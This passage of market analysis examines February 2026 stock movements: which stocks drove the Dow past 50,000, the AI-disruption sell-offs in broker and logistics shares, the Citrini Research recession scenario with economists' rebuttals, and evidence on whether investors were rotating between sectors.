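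Goldman Sachs shares were trading near $930 that afternoon, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Top Dow Contributors Over the Past 10,000 Points* (2026), and were up 4.2%, according to Towfighi's *Stocks hit historic milestone as Dow crosses 50,000 points for first time*. Those figures imply a previous close of about $892.50 (930 ÷ 1.042) and a rise of about $37.50. At 6.16 Dow points per dollar, that rise added about 231 points to the index.

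Caterpillar shares were up 6.4%, or $43.52, at $721.83 in the early afternoon, according to *Dow Surges 1,020+ Points Toward 50,000 as Nvidia, Caterpillar Lead; Amazon Slumps* (2026). That rise added 268 points to the Dow.

| Company | Share price | Change on 6 February | Effect on the Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | $721.83 | +$43.52 | +268 points |
| Goldman Sachs | about $930 | about +$37.50 | +231 points |
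| Nvidia | $185.41 | +$13.53 | +83 points |
| Microsoft | $401.14 | +$7.47 | +46 points |
| 3M | $171.76 | +$6.68 | +41 points |
| Amazon | $210.32 | −$12.37 | −76 points |
| The other 24 members | | about +$100 | about +614 points |
| All 30 | | +$196 | +1,207 points |

The prices for Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are from the close. The prices for Caterpillar, Goldman Sachs and 3M are from the afternoon, so their effects on the Dow could be off by ten or twenty points.

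Goldman Sachs and Caterpillar together added about 499 points, or 41% of the day's gain, although they made up only a fifth of the index. The Dow closed 116 points above 50,000, so it would have finished below that level if either stock had been flat. Nvidia rose by a larger percentage than either and gained more than $300 billion in market value, but it added less than a third as many points as Caterpillar because its share price was much lower.

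Most of the Dow's rise of 1,044 points in the six trading days to Friday 6 February came from the 27 companies other than Goldman Sachs, Caterpillar and Microsoft. Much of what Goldman Sachs and Caterpillar gained on Friday only made up for their losses on Wednesday and Thursday. Goldman Sachs fell from $940 on 29 January to $930, which took about 60 points off the Dow over the six days. Caterpillar rose from $665 and added about 350 points, while Microsoft took off 199.

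Caterpillar's role also makes it harder to attribute the Dow's rise to investors moving away from AI. In *Dow Jones Industrial Average hits record 50,000 points*, Valetkevitch, Randewich and Cherian (2026) attributed the strength of Caterpillar and other cyclical shares to expected interest rate cuts and to tax cuts and spending under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Caterpillar had gained more than 50% in 2025 and, by the day of the record, another 26% so far in 2026, while Nvidia was down 0.5% for the year. But Caterpillar also sells generators to data centres, so some investors may have bought its shares as a bet on AI.

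### The climb from 40,000

The Dow first closed above 40,000 on 17 May 2024. It dropped below 37,000 in April 2025, when Trump's tariffs alarmed investors. The Wall Street Journal reported that Goldman Sachs, Caterpillar, IBM, American Express and JPMorgan, in that order, added the most points over the whole climb to 50,000. It attributed their gains to a strong economy and to interest rates that fell along with inflation.

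Three of the five are financial companies. IBM is the only technology company, and none of the big AI spenders is on the list. The climb partly reflected the strength of the old economy, but the ranking depends on share prices as well as on performance. Goldman Sachs, at $930 a share, counted for more than three times as much in the Dow as Apple at $275. Even if Verizon's share price had doubled from $40, it would have added only 246 points at February's divisor, too few for the top five and about as many as Goldman Sachs added on the day of the record alone.

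### The dispute over the Dow as a gauge

The record revived an old argument over whether the Dow is worth following. The following week, the money manager Fisher Investments published *Dow 50,000*, an article that called the Dow "a broken index" and gave five reasons to ignore the milestone.

Its main objection was to price weighting. The paint maker Sherwin-Williams, worth $90 billion, made up 4.5% of the Dow because its shares cost $364, while Walmart, worth $1 trillion, made up only 1.6% because its shares cost $129. The objection is correct, and price weighting is why Caterpillar could move the Dow more than Nvidia did on 6 February.

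Fisher Investments also called the choice of the Dow's members arbitrary. A committee picks them by loose standards, such as an "excellent" reputation, and can be slow to add companies. Nvidia was worth $2 trillion by February 2024 and $3 trillion by June, but the committee did not add it until November.

Having only 30 companies is a smaller problem for the Dow than giving them odd weights. Fisher Investments put their combined value at $22 trillion, compared with almost $60 trillion for the S&P 500, so the Dow covers more than a third of the larger index's value with 6% as many companies.

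Fisher Investments calculated that the Dow had risen by 71.8% since October 2022 and the S&P 500 by 94.1%. That comparison is fair for those years, when giant technology companies led the market, but the two indexes have grown at nearly the same rate since 1977. Fisher also compared the Dow's gain of about 658% since the low of the 2007 to 2009 bear market with a gain of more than 1,315% for the S&P 500. This is misleading because only the S&P 500 figure includes reinvested dividends, which account for some of the gap.

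In an interview, Hamish Preston, head of US equities at S&P Dow Jones Indices, rejected the idea that the Dow is antiquated. The committee has changed the index's members 136 times since 1896, and companies added in the past 30 years accounted for around half of the rise from 40,000 to 50,000. Technology was also the Dow's second-largest sector.

Preston also argued that the Dow has an unusually long real history. Many newer indexes include returns for years before they existed, which their creators calculated using assumptions chosen with the benefit of hindsight. The Dow's record shows what investors saw at the time. Its different mix of industries may also be useful to someone who wants to depend less on technology.

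These are good reasons to keep the Dow, but they don't address the complaint about weighting. Newer members such as Nvidia can also have odd weights, and an index can have a long, honestly kept record and still measure the market badly. When the committee replaced Verizon with Alphabet in June, S&P Dow Jones Indices noted that Verizon made up only half a percentage point of the index because its share price was low. Replacing one member fixes that case but doesn't change the rule that caused it. S&P Dow Jones Indices earns fees from products based on the Dow, and Fisher Investments sells portfolio management, so neither is disinterested.

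The Dow's 2.5% gain that week reflected more than its weighting by share price, however. The S&P MidCap 400, an index of medium-sized US companies, gained 4.4%, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller ones, gained 2.2%. Both weight companies by market value, so a high share price alone doesn't give a company more influence on the index. They also contain few of the giant technology companies that held back the S&P 500.

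## 9 to 27 February: the selling spreads beyond software

After its record close on 6 February, the Dow set new records on each of the next two trading days. The second, on Tuesday 10 February, was 50,188.14, only 72 points above the 6 February close. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite fell that day. *Dow Nabs Third-Straight Record Close as S&P 500, Nasdaq Slide* (Schaeffer's, 2026) mentioned weak retail sales for December and pressure on financial shares after the start-up Altruist released an AI tool for tax planning.

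The Dow could rise anyway because it didn't include the insurance brokers and wealth managers that fell hardest that week. Financial companies made up more than a quarter of the index, but they were large banks, card companies and the insurer Travelers.

### Four industries in four days

From Monday to Thursday, investors sold a different industry each day.

| Day | Industry | Apparent trigger | Falls that day |
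|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Insurance brokers | Insurify's AI app for insurance shoppers | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Arthur J. Gallagher 9.9%, Aon 9.3% |
| 10 February | Wealth managers | Altruist's tax-planning tool, Hazel | Raymond James 8.85%, Charles Schwab 7.5%, Ameriprise 6.25% |
| 11 February | Property services | General fear of AI | Cushman & Wakefield 14%, Newmark 13.4%, CBRE 12%, JLL 12% |
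| 12 February | Trucking and logistics | Algorhythm's freight platform, SemiCab | Landstar 16%, C.H. Robinson 15%, Kuehne + Nagel 13%, DSV 11% |

On Monday, Willis Towers Watson shares had their worst day since November 2008, according to Hughes (2026) in *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*. Robinson (2026) in *The February 9 Fallacy* put the brokers' combined loss at more than $20 billion and also blamed a second app, from a company called Tuio.

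The reaction was strong given that the app was for people shopping for car insurance, while Aon and Willis Towers Watson mostly arrange complicated cover for businesses. Cindy Chen, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told S&P Global that the short-term effect on the major brokers should be "relatively limited". Even Insurify's co-chief executive, Giorgos Zacharia, called the fall a possible overreaction, though he expected many other brokers to release similar apps. By Thursday's close, Willis Towers Watson had recovered slightly, but Gallagher's loss for the week had grown to 17.9%.

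Altruist's tool helps financial advisers tailor their strategies to clients, but ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026) reported that shares in Schwab, Raymond James and LPL had their worst day since April. The other falls in the table come from Ponsi's *Can Charles Schwab Recover After Hazel AI Tool Sparks Bloodbath?* (2026). In InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities*, Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence explained the worry that if every firm's advisers work faster, competition may force the firms to pass on the savings as lower fees, and some firms may lose clients to others.

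Nobody seems to have identified a product that set off Wednesday's fall in property services shares. Bisnow's *5 Major Brokerages' Stocks Plummet Amid Fears Of AI Impacts* reported that JLL, CBRE and Cushman fell even though they were among the firms in their industry that relied most on their own AI platforms. On Thursday, CBRE lost almost 9% more and JLL another 7.6%, while the office landlord SL Green lost about 5%, according to GeoSquare's *US Real Estate Stocks Plunge Amid AI Disruption Fears* (2026). Over the two days, CBRE lost about 20% of its value and JLL about 19%.

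The trucking sell-off had the weakest trigger, a claim by Algorhythm Holdings that its SemiCab platform had cut the distance trucks drove empty by 70%. Algorhythm had sold karaoke machines until August 2025, and its stock market value was $6 million, according to Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* (2026). Freight brokers such as C.H. Robinson earn fees by matching loads with trucks, so software that did this much better could threaten them. But Algorhythm had based the claim on a white paper and made it on Monday, and trucking shares didn't fall until Thursday. *This trucking company is AI's latest casualty* (Assis, 2026) quotes Jonathan Chappell, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, who called the claim "the best and only reason" he had heard for the fall.

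C.H. Robinson fell by a record 24% at one point on Thursday, and the Russell 3000 Trucking Index lost 6.6%. The selling also spread to logistics companies in Europe and to the drug distributors McKesson and Cardinal Health, which each lost about 4%, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*.

Most of these companies are middlemen. Insurance, property and freight brokers earn fees for finding and arranging deals, and wealth managers earn them for advice. Investors who thought AI could do such work cheaply had a reason to sell all of them, even if that week's products were trivial. That belief explains the choice of industries better than the products do, but not why investors sold that week.

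E*TRADE's *Market weathers "disruptive" week* (2026) noted that many of the falls had moderated or partly reversed by Friday, and suggested that emotion had driven them. Strategists at Morgan Stanley, E*TRADE's parent company, called the selling of wealth managers "outsized and overdone". Property services firms are a counterexample, because DW found a month later that their valuations had been largely stagnant since their fall, whereas one would expect a recovery after a brief panic.

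### The Dow falls on 12 February

On Thursday 12 February, the Dow fell 669 points, or 1.3%, to close at 49,451.98. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% and the Nasdaq Composite 2.0%, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026).

AppLovin, whose software helps mobile apps sell advertising, fell 19.7% even though its quarterly profit beat forecasts. It had already lost 32.2% since the start of the year, and the day's fall took its loss to about 46% in six weeks. Its chief executive, Adam Foroughi, complained of a "disconnect" between market sentiment and the company's business. But the sellers were worried about later years, and one good quarter is weak evidence about those.

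Cisco, a networking equipment maker in the Dow, fell 12.3% even though it had also beaten forecasts. The company had indicated that its profit margin might fall in the current quarter. Analysts pointed to the price of computer memory, which the AI build-out had pushed up. Cisco's problem, unlike AppLovin's, was therefore that AI might raise its costs.

Some shares rose on the same day. Equinix, which runs data centres, gained 10.4% because its forecasts for 2026 were better than expected, even though its latest results fell short of expectations. Walmart rose 3.8% and did more than any other company to support the S&P 500. Its share price was near $130, so the gain added only about 30 points to the Dow.

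Investors also bought government bonds, which they had barely done the week before. The yield on 10-year Treasuries fell from 4.18% to 4.10% on Thursday and ended the week at 4.06%, its lowest in nine weeks. Strategists at the bank UBS warned that AI would cause more defaults among companies with weak credit, and that this could eventually make borrowing more expensive for the companies spending on AI too. Lenders did not seem to share the concern yet. Credit spreads on corporate bonds changed little that week, according to LPL Research's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026).

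LPL Research's figures for the S&P 500 sectors run to the afternoon of Friday 13 February:

| Sector | Week | Since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | +7.1% | +8.7% |
| Real estate | +3.9% | +8.4% |
| Materials | +3.8% | +16.7% |
| Energy | +1.7% | +21.3% |
| Consumer staples | +1.5% | +15.8% |
| Industrials | +0.6% | +12.3% |
| Health care | +0.1% | +1.9% |
| Information technology | −1.4% | −4.4% |
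| Consumer discretionary | −1.6% | −4.5% |
| Communication services | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| Financials | −4.9% | −6.0% |

Seven of the 11 sectors were up, as was the S&P 500 Equal Weight index, while the Magnificent Seven were down more than 2%. The real estate sector gained almost 4% in a week when property brokers' shares crashed, because the sector consists mostly of companies that own buildings, towers and data centres.

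The technology sector's largest falls that week were in IT services, at 9.7%, and in computers and peripherals, at 7.4%. Software shares as a group gained 0.1%, despite AppLovin's plunge. Economic news doesn't explain the week's losses well, because employers had added 130,000 jobs in January, about twice as many as economists expected, and inflation was slightly lower than forecast.

### The Citrini scenario

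On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small firm that publishes investment research on Substack, released an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, who founded the firm in 2023, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah. Van Geelen was already the most popular finance writer on Substack (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*).

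Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028, with US unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500 38% below its October 2026 peak. In the preface, Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction". Earlier fears about AI shares had mostly been that AI would disappoint, but in this scenario AI causes the crisis by working extremely well.

The story starts with software and much the same threats that Shipp had described. A large company negotiates a 30% discount on a program by threatening to build its own version with AI. When ServiceNow's clients cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

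In the essay's scenario, middlemen lose business next. AI agents shop on people's behalf and compare every price, which people rarely have the patience to do. Food delivery apps lose customers who used them out of habit, insurers lose those who renewed without looking around, and estate agents' commissions shrink. The agents also avoid the 2% to 3% fee that merchants pay on card purchases, which hurts Mastercard and American Express. Much of this resembles what investors had feared two weeks earlier, so the essay gave many of them a theory to support trades they had already made.

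Citrini Research's central argument describes a loop in which companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, the companies that sell to them lose revenue, and those companies then buy more AI to protect their profits. A fall in demand would normally make companies cut investment, including in AI, but Citrini argues that companies pay for AI out of wages. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI switches to $70 million and $20 million. Its AI spending quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million.

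Relatively few layoffs do a lot of damage in this scenario because the people who lose their jobs are well paid. Citrini Research says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all US consumer spending. It estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending by 3% to 4%, after a delay while people use up their savings.

The loop then reaches the financial system. Private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system and the public bond market, have lent heavily to software makers, assuming that subscriptions would keep renewing. In 2027 the customer service company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers owned by the fund managers supply some of the money for such loans, so the losses reach ordinary savers. Lenders then begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because borrowers with excellent credit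 records took out their loans on salaries they no longer earn.

In the scenario, Nvidia still reports record revenue and the hyperscalers keep building data centres while the rest of the economy contracts. An investor who believed it would have sold shares in software, payment and private credit companies and kept those in AI suppliers.

### Monday 23 February

The next day, the Dow fell 821.91 points, or 1.7%, while the S&P 500 lost 1.0% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.1%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Software and cybersecurity companies were among the biggest losers.

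Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". "Partly" is the important word, because investors had at least three other reasons to sell:

- On Friday 20 February, the Supreme Court had ruled against many of President Trump's tariffs. Trump announced a temporary replacement of 10% the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday.
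- Anthropic promoted new abilities of its programming tool, Claude Code. These included modernising programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still run on IBM's mainframe computers.
- The previous week, the Financial Times had reported that Blue Owl Capital, a large private credit manager, was restricting investors' withdrawals.

The timing doesn't show how much the tariffs and the essay each contributed to Monday's fall. The S&P 500 opened almost flat and briefly rose before it fell, according to *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026). By then, investors had known about both the tariffs and the essay for at least several hours.

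The best evidence that the Citrini essay moved prices is the fall in American Express, by 7.2%, and Capital One, by 8.8%, on fears that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes. The essay's scenario names both companies and makes the same argument. KKR fell 8.9% and Ares 7.0%, but their falls are weaker evidence. Although the scenario includes KKR, Blue Owl's restrictions had already hurt such firms the week before. IBM, which is not in the scenario, fell 13.1%, and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* attributed that fall to the COBOL news.

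IBM and American Express were also the reason the Dow, which is weighted by share price, did worse than the other indexes. IBM's shares fell $33.78 and American Express's fell $24.94. At 6.16 points per dollar, they took about 208 and 154 points off the Dow, together 44% of its fall. Price weighting had helped the Dow on 6 February.

The Dow passed 50,000 on 6 February. From that day's close to 23 February, it fell 2.6%, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.8%. An investor who bought the Dow at that close to avoid the trouble in technology would have lost more than one who bought the Nasdaq Composite.

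### The economists' objections

Many economists thought the scenario was wrong. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog associated with Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, argued that there is not. According to the post, if AI produces far more goods and services, somebody must be buying them, or the owners of AI would have no revenue. If unemployment rises, prices fall until people can afford the new output. The post conceded that the distribution of income might be unpleasant, but argued that this was a different problem from a collapse in demand.

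The trading firm Citadel Securities published a longer reply by its strategist Frank Flight. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) relied on the identity that economists use to measure a country's output:

Output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

If output rises, at least one item on the right side of the equation must rise too. Citrini Research had used "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Flight argues that measured output can't keep rising while total demand collapses.

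This is a good objection to Ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out the recession. In the scenario, output grows quickly at first and then shrinks for two quarters in a row by the middle of 2027. Falling output and falling demand are consistent with the identity. The disagreement is over whether other spending would replace what the laid-off workers stop buying.

Suppose companies cut wages by $100 billion and keep the money as profit. If the workers would have spent $90 billion of it and shareholders spend only $30 billion, consumption falls by $60 billion. Demand holds up if companies invest an extra $60 billion, if the government spends it, or if prices fall enough for other people to buy more. Flight accepted that shareholders spend less of their income than workers do, but expected investment, lower prices and government support to make up the difference. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative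 economic growth?* described how demand could still fall far enough to shrink the economy if automation moves income from workers who would spend it to owners who already have most of what they want.

Flight's other arguments were about how fast AI would spread. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Survey data from the St Louis Fed showed that the share of people who used AI at work every day was fairly stable. Replacing office workers on a large scale would need far more computing power, and if that power cost more than the workers, companies would stop replacing them. This limit applies only while computing power is scarce, and Citrini Research had assumed that AI would keep getting cheaper.

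Flight also pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. That matters for the scenario's claim that AI layoffs began in early 2026, but less for its other claims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, wrote that the essay described software jobs as already collapsing. But the essay places the collapse in job postings at the end of 2026, so a rise in February couldn't refute that part of the scenario.

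Flight concluded that a lasting fall in demand would require near-total replacement of labour, almost no government response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. That seems too strict a test for a recession with 10% unemployment, since the US had one in 2009 without near-total replacement of labour.

Some of the critics' colleagues found a weaker version of the argument plausible. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited the "Engels' pause", a period during Britain's Industrial Revolution when output per person rose but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who coined the term, told the Financial Times that he thought the US and Britain had been in another pause since the early 1970s. A long squeeze on wages would hurt many workers and the companies that sell to them, but it would not necessarily cause a crash.

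### The end of the month

The software fund IGV recovered some of its losses on Tuesday 24 February. Nvidia then reported strong results, and its shares fell. The Citrini scenario can't explain the fall, since Nvidia prospers in it. Investors may have feared that Nvidia's customers were overspending on data centres, or the share price may already have reflected expectations of excellent results, as with AMD three weeks earlier.

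The Dow ended February at about 49,000, roughly 1,200 points below its record. It had gained 2.5% in the first week but finished the month up only 0.2%. S&P Global supplied the figures below for the Dow, the S&P 500, the Russell 2000 and the three sectors.

| Index or group | Change in February |
|---|---|
| Utilities sector | +9.9% |
| Russell 2000 | +0.7% |
| Dow | +0.2% |
| S&P 500 | −0.9% |
| Nasdaq-100 | −2.3% |
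| Information technology sector | −4% |
| Consumer discretionary sector | −5.4% |
| Magnificent Seven | −7.3% |
| Software shares | −9.9% |

These figures are best read as price returns, which leave out dividends. Dividends would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the S&P 500's return over a single month, and less to the returns of the Magnificent Seven and software companies, most of which pay small dividends or none.

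The Magnificent Seven made up about a third of the S&P 500, so their 7.3% fall alone would have taken about 2.4% off the index. The S&P 500 lost only 0.9%, so its other members gained about 2% on average, weighted by size. Seven of the 11 sectors rose. All 31 utilities gained, and energy was the second-best sector.

Performance varied widely within sectors. Only 19 of the 48 consumer discretionary companies fell, but they included Amazon and Tesla, which are so large that the sector had the worst month of any. Technology companies accounted for six of the ten best-performing shares in the S&P 500, even though their sector lost 4%. The worst performer was EPAM Systems, a developer of software for other companies, whose shares fell more than 32%. Its finance chief said clients had been slow to settle their budgets at the start of the year.

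## Rotation or crisis: how analysts read the split in February

Most analysts called February's split a rotation. The exchange operator Nasdaq described it as "rotation rather than liquidation", meaning that investors were swapping some shares for others, not selling everything to raise cash. This reading implies that other shares rose while AI-exposed ones fell, that investors made the switch on purpose, and that there was no general crisis. These claims need to be tested separately, because other shares could have risen on their own good news even if nobody had swapped anything, and investors may switch on purpose at the start of a crisis, when they move into safer shares.

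### How much the other shares gained

In February the Magnificent Seven fell 7.3% and the S&P 500 fell 0.9%. The index's return is a weighted average of the seven's return and everyone else's, so it is possible to solve for the others:

Others' return = (−0.9% + w × 7.3%) ÷ (1 − w)

Here w is the seven companies' share of the index's value. Gabriel (2026), in *Mega-caps may be stumbling, but the equal-weighted S&P 500 is rumbling*, put this share at more than 30% in the middle of the month. The other companies, weighted by size, gained 1.8% if w was 30%, 2.3% if it was a third, and 2.5% if it was 35%.

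The estimate depends more on how far the seven fell. If 7.3% is a simple average of the seven companies, their loss weighted by size could have been different, and a loss of 5% would leave the others with a gain of little more than 1%. The others' gain would disappear only if the seven had lost just 2.7%, so the others almost certainly rose, though the exact amount is uncertain.

The whole index was worth $61.82 trillion, so the seven lost roughly $1.5 trillion and the others gained roughly $0.95 trillion. These amounts don't have to match, because the value lost when one share's price falls isn't transferred to other shares.

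The other companies also include the software makers that AI threatens. *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that the S&P 500's software and services companies had lost 18% of their value, or $1.2 trillion, since the start of the year. They were still worth about $5.5 trillion. Microsoft accounted for about $3 trillion of that, so the rest of the group made up around 4% of the index. If the software companies other than Microsoft fell by 10%, like software shares in general, the remaining companies gained about 3%.

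The typical company's shares did better still. By 13 February the S&P 500 Equal Weight Index was up 5.8% for the year, according to Gabriel, while the ordinary index was down slightly. The equal-weight index had also set 13 record closes, compared with four for the ordinary index. Its lead over the ordinary index since the end of October had grown from about 3% in late January to 8.5%, so most of it came in about two weeks.

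Share price swings are also consistent with a rotation. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that US indexes became more volatile over the winter, but individual shares became far more so (BIS, 2026). If one share rises 3% and another of the same size falls 3%, an index of the two doesn't move. In a general crisis, most shares fall together, and the index swings almost as much as they do.

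### The winners' links to AI

Stephen Hoedt, head of equities at Key Private Bank, called the month's trading "the anti-AI trade". *February's 'panic' rotation in stocks sets the stage for more tumult* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying that the buying had "nothing to do with economic conditions" and that investors were looking for companies AI would not affect. The evidence was that cyclical and defensive shares had risen together. By late February consumer staples were up 14.2% for the year, industrials 13% and materials 15.7%. Hoedt could not recall another time in the past ten years when both had rallied while technology fell.

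Consumer staples support this view best, because AI is unlikely to replace products such as shampoo and data centres need little of them. Industrials and materials support it less well. Ken Mahoney, who runs Mahoney Asset Management, told Wang that those sectors were rising because of "physical AI", meaning that power grids, data centres and factories need their products. If he is right, investors who bought those shares were betting on AI.

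In *The 'K shaped' stock market* (2026), Rothschild & Co sorted global industries into three baskets, weighted them equally and followed them from the start of October 2025 to 5 March 2026.

| Basket | Industries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI beneficiaries | Capital goods, semiconductors, utilities | Best |
| AI insulated | Cars and parts, food, drink and tobacco, drug makers, property trusts | Middle |
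| AI exposed | Media, diversified financials, software and services | Worst |

The bank's "AI exposed" basket roughly matches the companies threatened by AI. The companies on the upper arm of its K were mostly AI suppliers, with old-economy companies in between. That contradicts the idea that investors were simply leaving AI.

Rothschild & Co chose the baskets by judgement, though, and some industries could go in more than one. It counted utilities as beneficiaries, presumably because data centres need electricity. Bank of America's strategists counted them among the safer businesses with physical assets that investors were fleeing to. The sector's 9.9% gain in February therefore supports either interpretation, depending on how utilities are classified.

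Chip makers are a cleaner test because they are clearly AI suppliers. Their shares should have led the market if investors mainly wanted AI suppliers, or fallen along with software if investors wanted nothing to do with AI. US semiconductor shares were up 1.4% for the year at the end of February, according to *Risk-On Appetite Strong in 2026* (Buchbinder, 2026). They did far better than software and far worse than staples. Probably some investors were avoiding AI while others were moving from the companies it threatened to the companies that equip it.

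The difference matters to anyone who rotated for safety. Unlike an investor who bought food producers, one who sold Microsoft to buy Caterpillar still depended partly on the hyperscalers' spending and would lose if they cut it.

### What fund managers said

Surveys can show at least part of what investors intended, which price movements can't, because the same sort of investor answers questions about both selling technology shares and buying others.

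Between 6 and 12 February, Bank of America polled 162 fund managers who oversee $440 billion. Henderson (2026), in *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High*, reported that managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark outnumbered those who held less by 5 percentage points, down from 19 in January. That was the largest drop since March 2025. Over the same month, the managers added to energy, materials and consumer staples. Baccardax (2026), in *AI Spending by U.S. Companies Have Fund Managers Looking Overseas for Stocks*, wrote that they were moving into energy and materials at the fastest pace since April 2022.

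The managers also gave a reason, with about 35% saying companies were overinvesting, a record in two decades of data. Baccardax instead reported the 35% as the share who said chief executives should strengthen their balance sheets before making new investments. Another question found that 30% saw the big technology companies' spending on AI as the most likely source of a credit crisis. The share who called an AI bubble the biggest risk fell to a quarter, from 45% in November.

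They were not preparing for a fall in the whole market. Masoni's *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting* reports that cash had risen only to 3.4% of their funds from January's record low of 3.2%, and that more of them expected a global boom than at any time since February 2022. Other answers, reported by Funds Society, show where they expected gains. Those who thought value shares would beat growth shares over the next year outnumbered those who thought the reverse by 43 percentage points, and those who held more emerging-market shares than their benchmark outnumbered those who held less by 49 points.

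This is good but limited evidence that the switch was deliberate. The managers as a group still held slightly more technology than their benchmarks, so they had trimmed their holdings rather than abandoned them. The survey also reports only totals, so the managers who sold technology may not be the ones who bought oil companies.

A second survey looked gloomier. Between 2 and 5 February, S&P Global surveyed just under 300 investment managers, whose firms ran about $3.5 trillion. Its measure of their risk appetite fell from 41% to 13%, according to S&P Global's *US investor risk appetite weakens for 1st time in 5 months* (2026). Managers who expected US shares to rise over the next 30 days outnumbered those who expected a fall by 42 points in January, but were outnumbered by 7 points in February.

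Timing may explain part of the contrast with Bank of America's result. The managers in S&P Global's survey responded during the four days when technology shares were falling, while Bank of America's survey opened on the day of the rally. The questions also differed, and a manager who fears the next month can still like shares for the year. The survey results agree on sectors. The managers in S&P Global's survey favoured industrials most for the first time in six years, and their net support for energy rose from 4% to 34%. S&P Global (2026) attributed these changes to scepticism about AI investment.

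### What investors bought and sold

Weekly flows of money in and out of funds give some idea of what investors did. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the data company LSEG Lipper, as reported by Catenaa, by Dogra in *US equity funds see outflows on rate-cut uncertainty, AI worries* (2026) and *US Equity Funds See Largest Weekly Inflow In Five Weeks*, and by Reuters in *Global equity fund inflows cool to a five-week low on AI concerns* (2026).

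| Week to | US equity funds | Technology funds | Industrials funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | +5.58 | −2.34 | +2.11 |
| 11 February | −1.42 | – | – |
| 18 February | +11.77 | +1.19 | +1.30 |
| 25 February | +2.01 | −0.26 | +1.50 |

The sector figures for the last week cover funds worldwide.

Investors put money into industrials funds in all three weeks for which there are figures, and on balance they took about $1.4 billion out of technology funds. That fits a rotation, but the technology outflow was less than a hundredth of 1% of the roughly $20 trillion that the S&P 500's technology companies were worth. Flows that small can't have caused the fall in prices, and show only which sectors one group of investors preferred.

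The biggest movement of money was out of the US. In the week to 11 February, investors withdrew $12.34 billion from funds that hold large US companies. They put $17.53 billion into European equity funds, the most in any week since at least 2022, as Dogra also reported. A week later, investors were putting money into US technology funds again.

Flows of money into and out of exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like any company's, followed a similar pattern over the whole month. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 Equal Weight took in $6.0 billion, while the QQQ fund, which follows the Nasdaq-100, lost $5.3 billion, according to S&P Global. Two funds that track the ordinary S&P 500 lost $15.6 billion between them, but a third gained $16.6 billion, so investors had mostly changed providers rather than abandoned large companies.

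One figure doesn't fit. The software fund IGV took in $3.4 billion in a month when software shares fell 9.9%. Some investors evidently thought the shares had become cheap. (Part of the inflow may instead reflect bets against software, because brokers sometimes create new shares of a fund to lend to short sellers.)

The short sellers were certainly acting on purpose. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Asianet Newsable reported that from 30 January to 5 February, hedge funds that trade through Goldman Sachs sold individual US shares short in the largest amounts since 2016. According to Mackenzie, by 24 February their bets against software shares were the largest since Goldman began tracking them in 2016, and their bets on those shares rising were the smallest.

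Hedge funds had recognized the risk to software before February. Goldman Sachs (2026) found that during 2025 they had already cut their net holdings of software to a five-year low and raised those of semiconductors to a five-year high. Anthropic's tools sped up this shift.

### Signs of forced or indiscriminate selling

Some investors were probably forced to sell. An investor who borrows to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall, because the lender demands more collateral, and will sell whatever is easiest to sell. Edmond de Rothschild Asset Management (a different firm from Rothschild & Co) argued, as quoted by Funds Society, that small investors who had lost money on cryptocurrencies were now "forced to unwind positions across all risk asset classes". The fall in Bitcoin on 5 February makes this plausible for that week, but the firm gave no figures for how much they sold.

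Hedge funds sold global shares in the week to 19 February at the fastest rate since the tariff turmoil of April 2025, according to Hedgeweek (2026). But the selling was only 1.4 standard deviations from the usual level. If weekly trading followed a normal distribution, selling that heavy would happen about four times a year. The funds sold financial shares most and bought energy, health care and staples.

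Hedge funds' leverage, the size of their holdings relative to their own money, rose in the week to 14 February, Hedgeweek reported. This is some evidence against forced selling, because forced sellers use the proceeds to repay loans, which usually lowers their leverage. However, losses can also raise leverage. If a fund has $100 of its own money and $200 of shares, and the shares lose 10%, it is left with $80 and $180, and its leverage rises from 2 to 2.25. But hedge funds' returns for the year were still broadly solid, despite some very bad days, so losses are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

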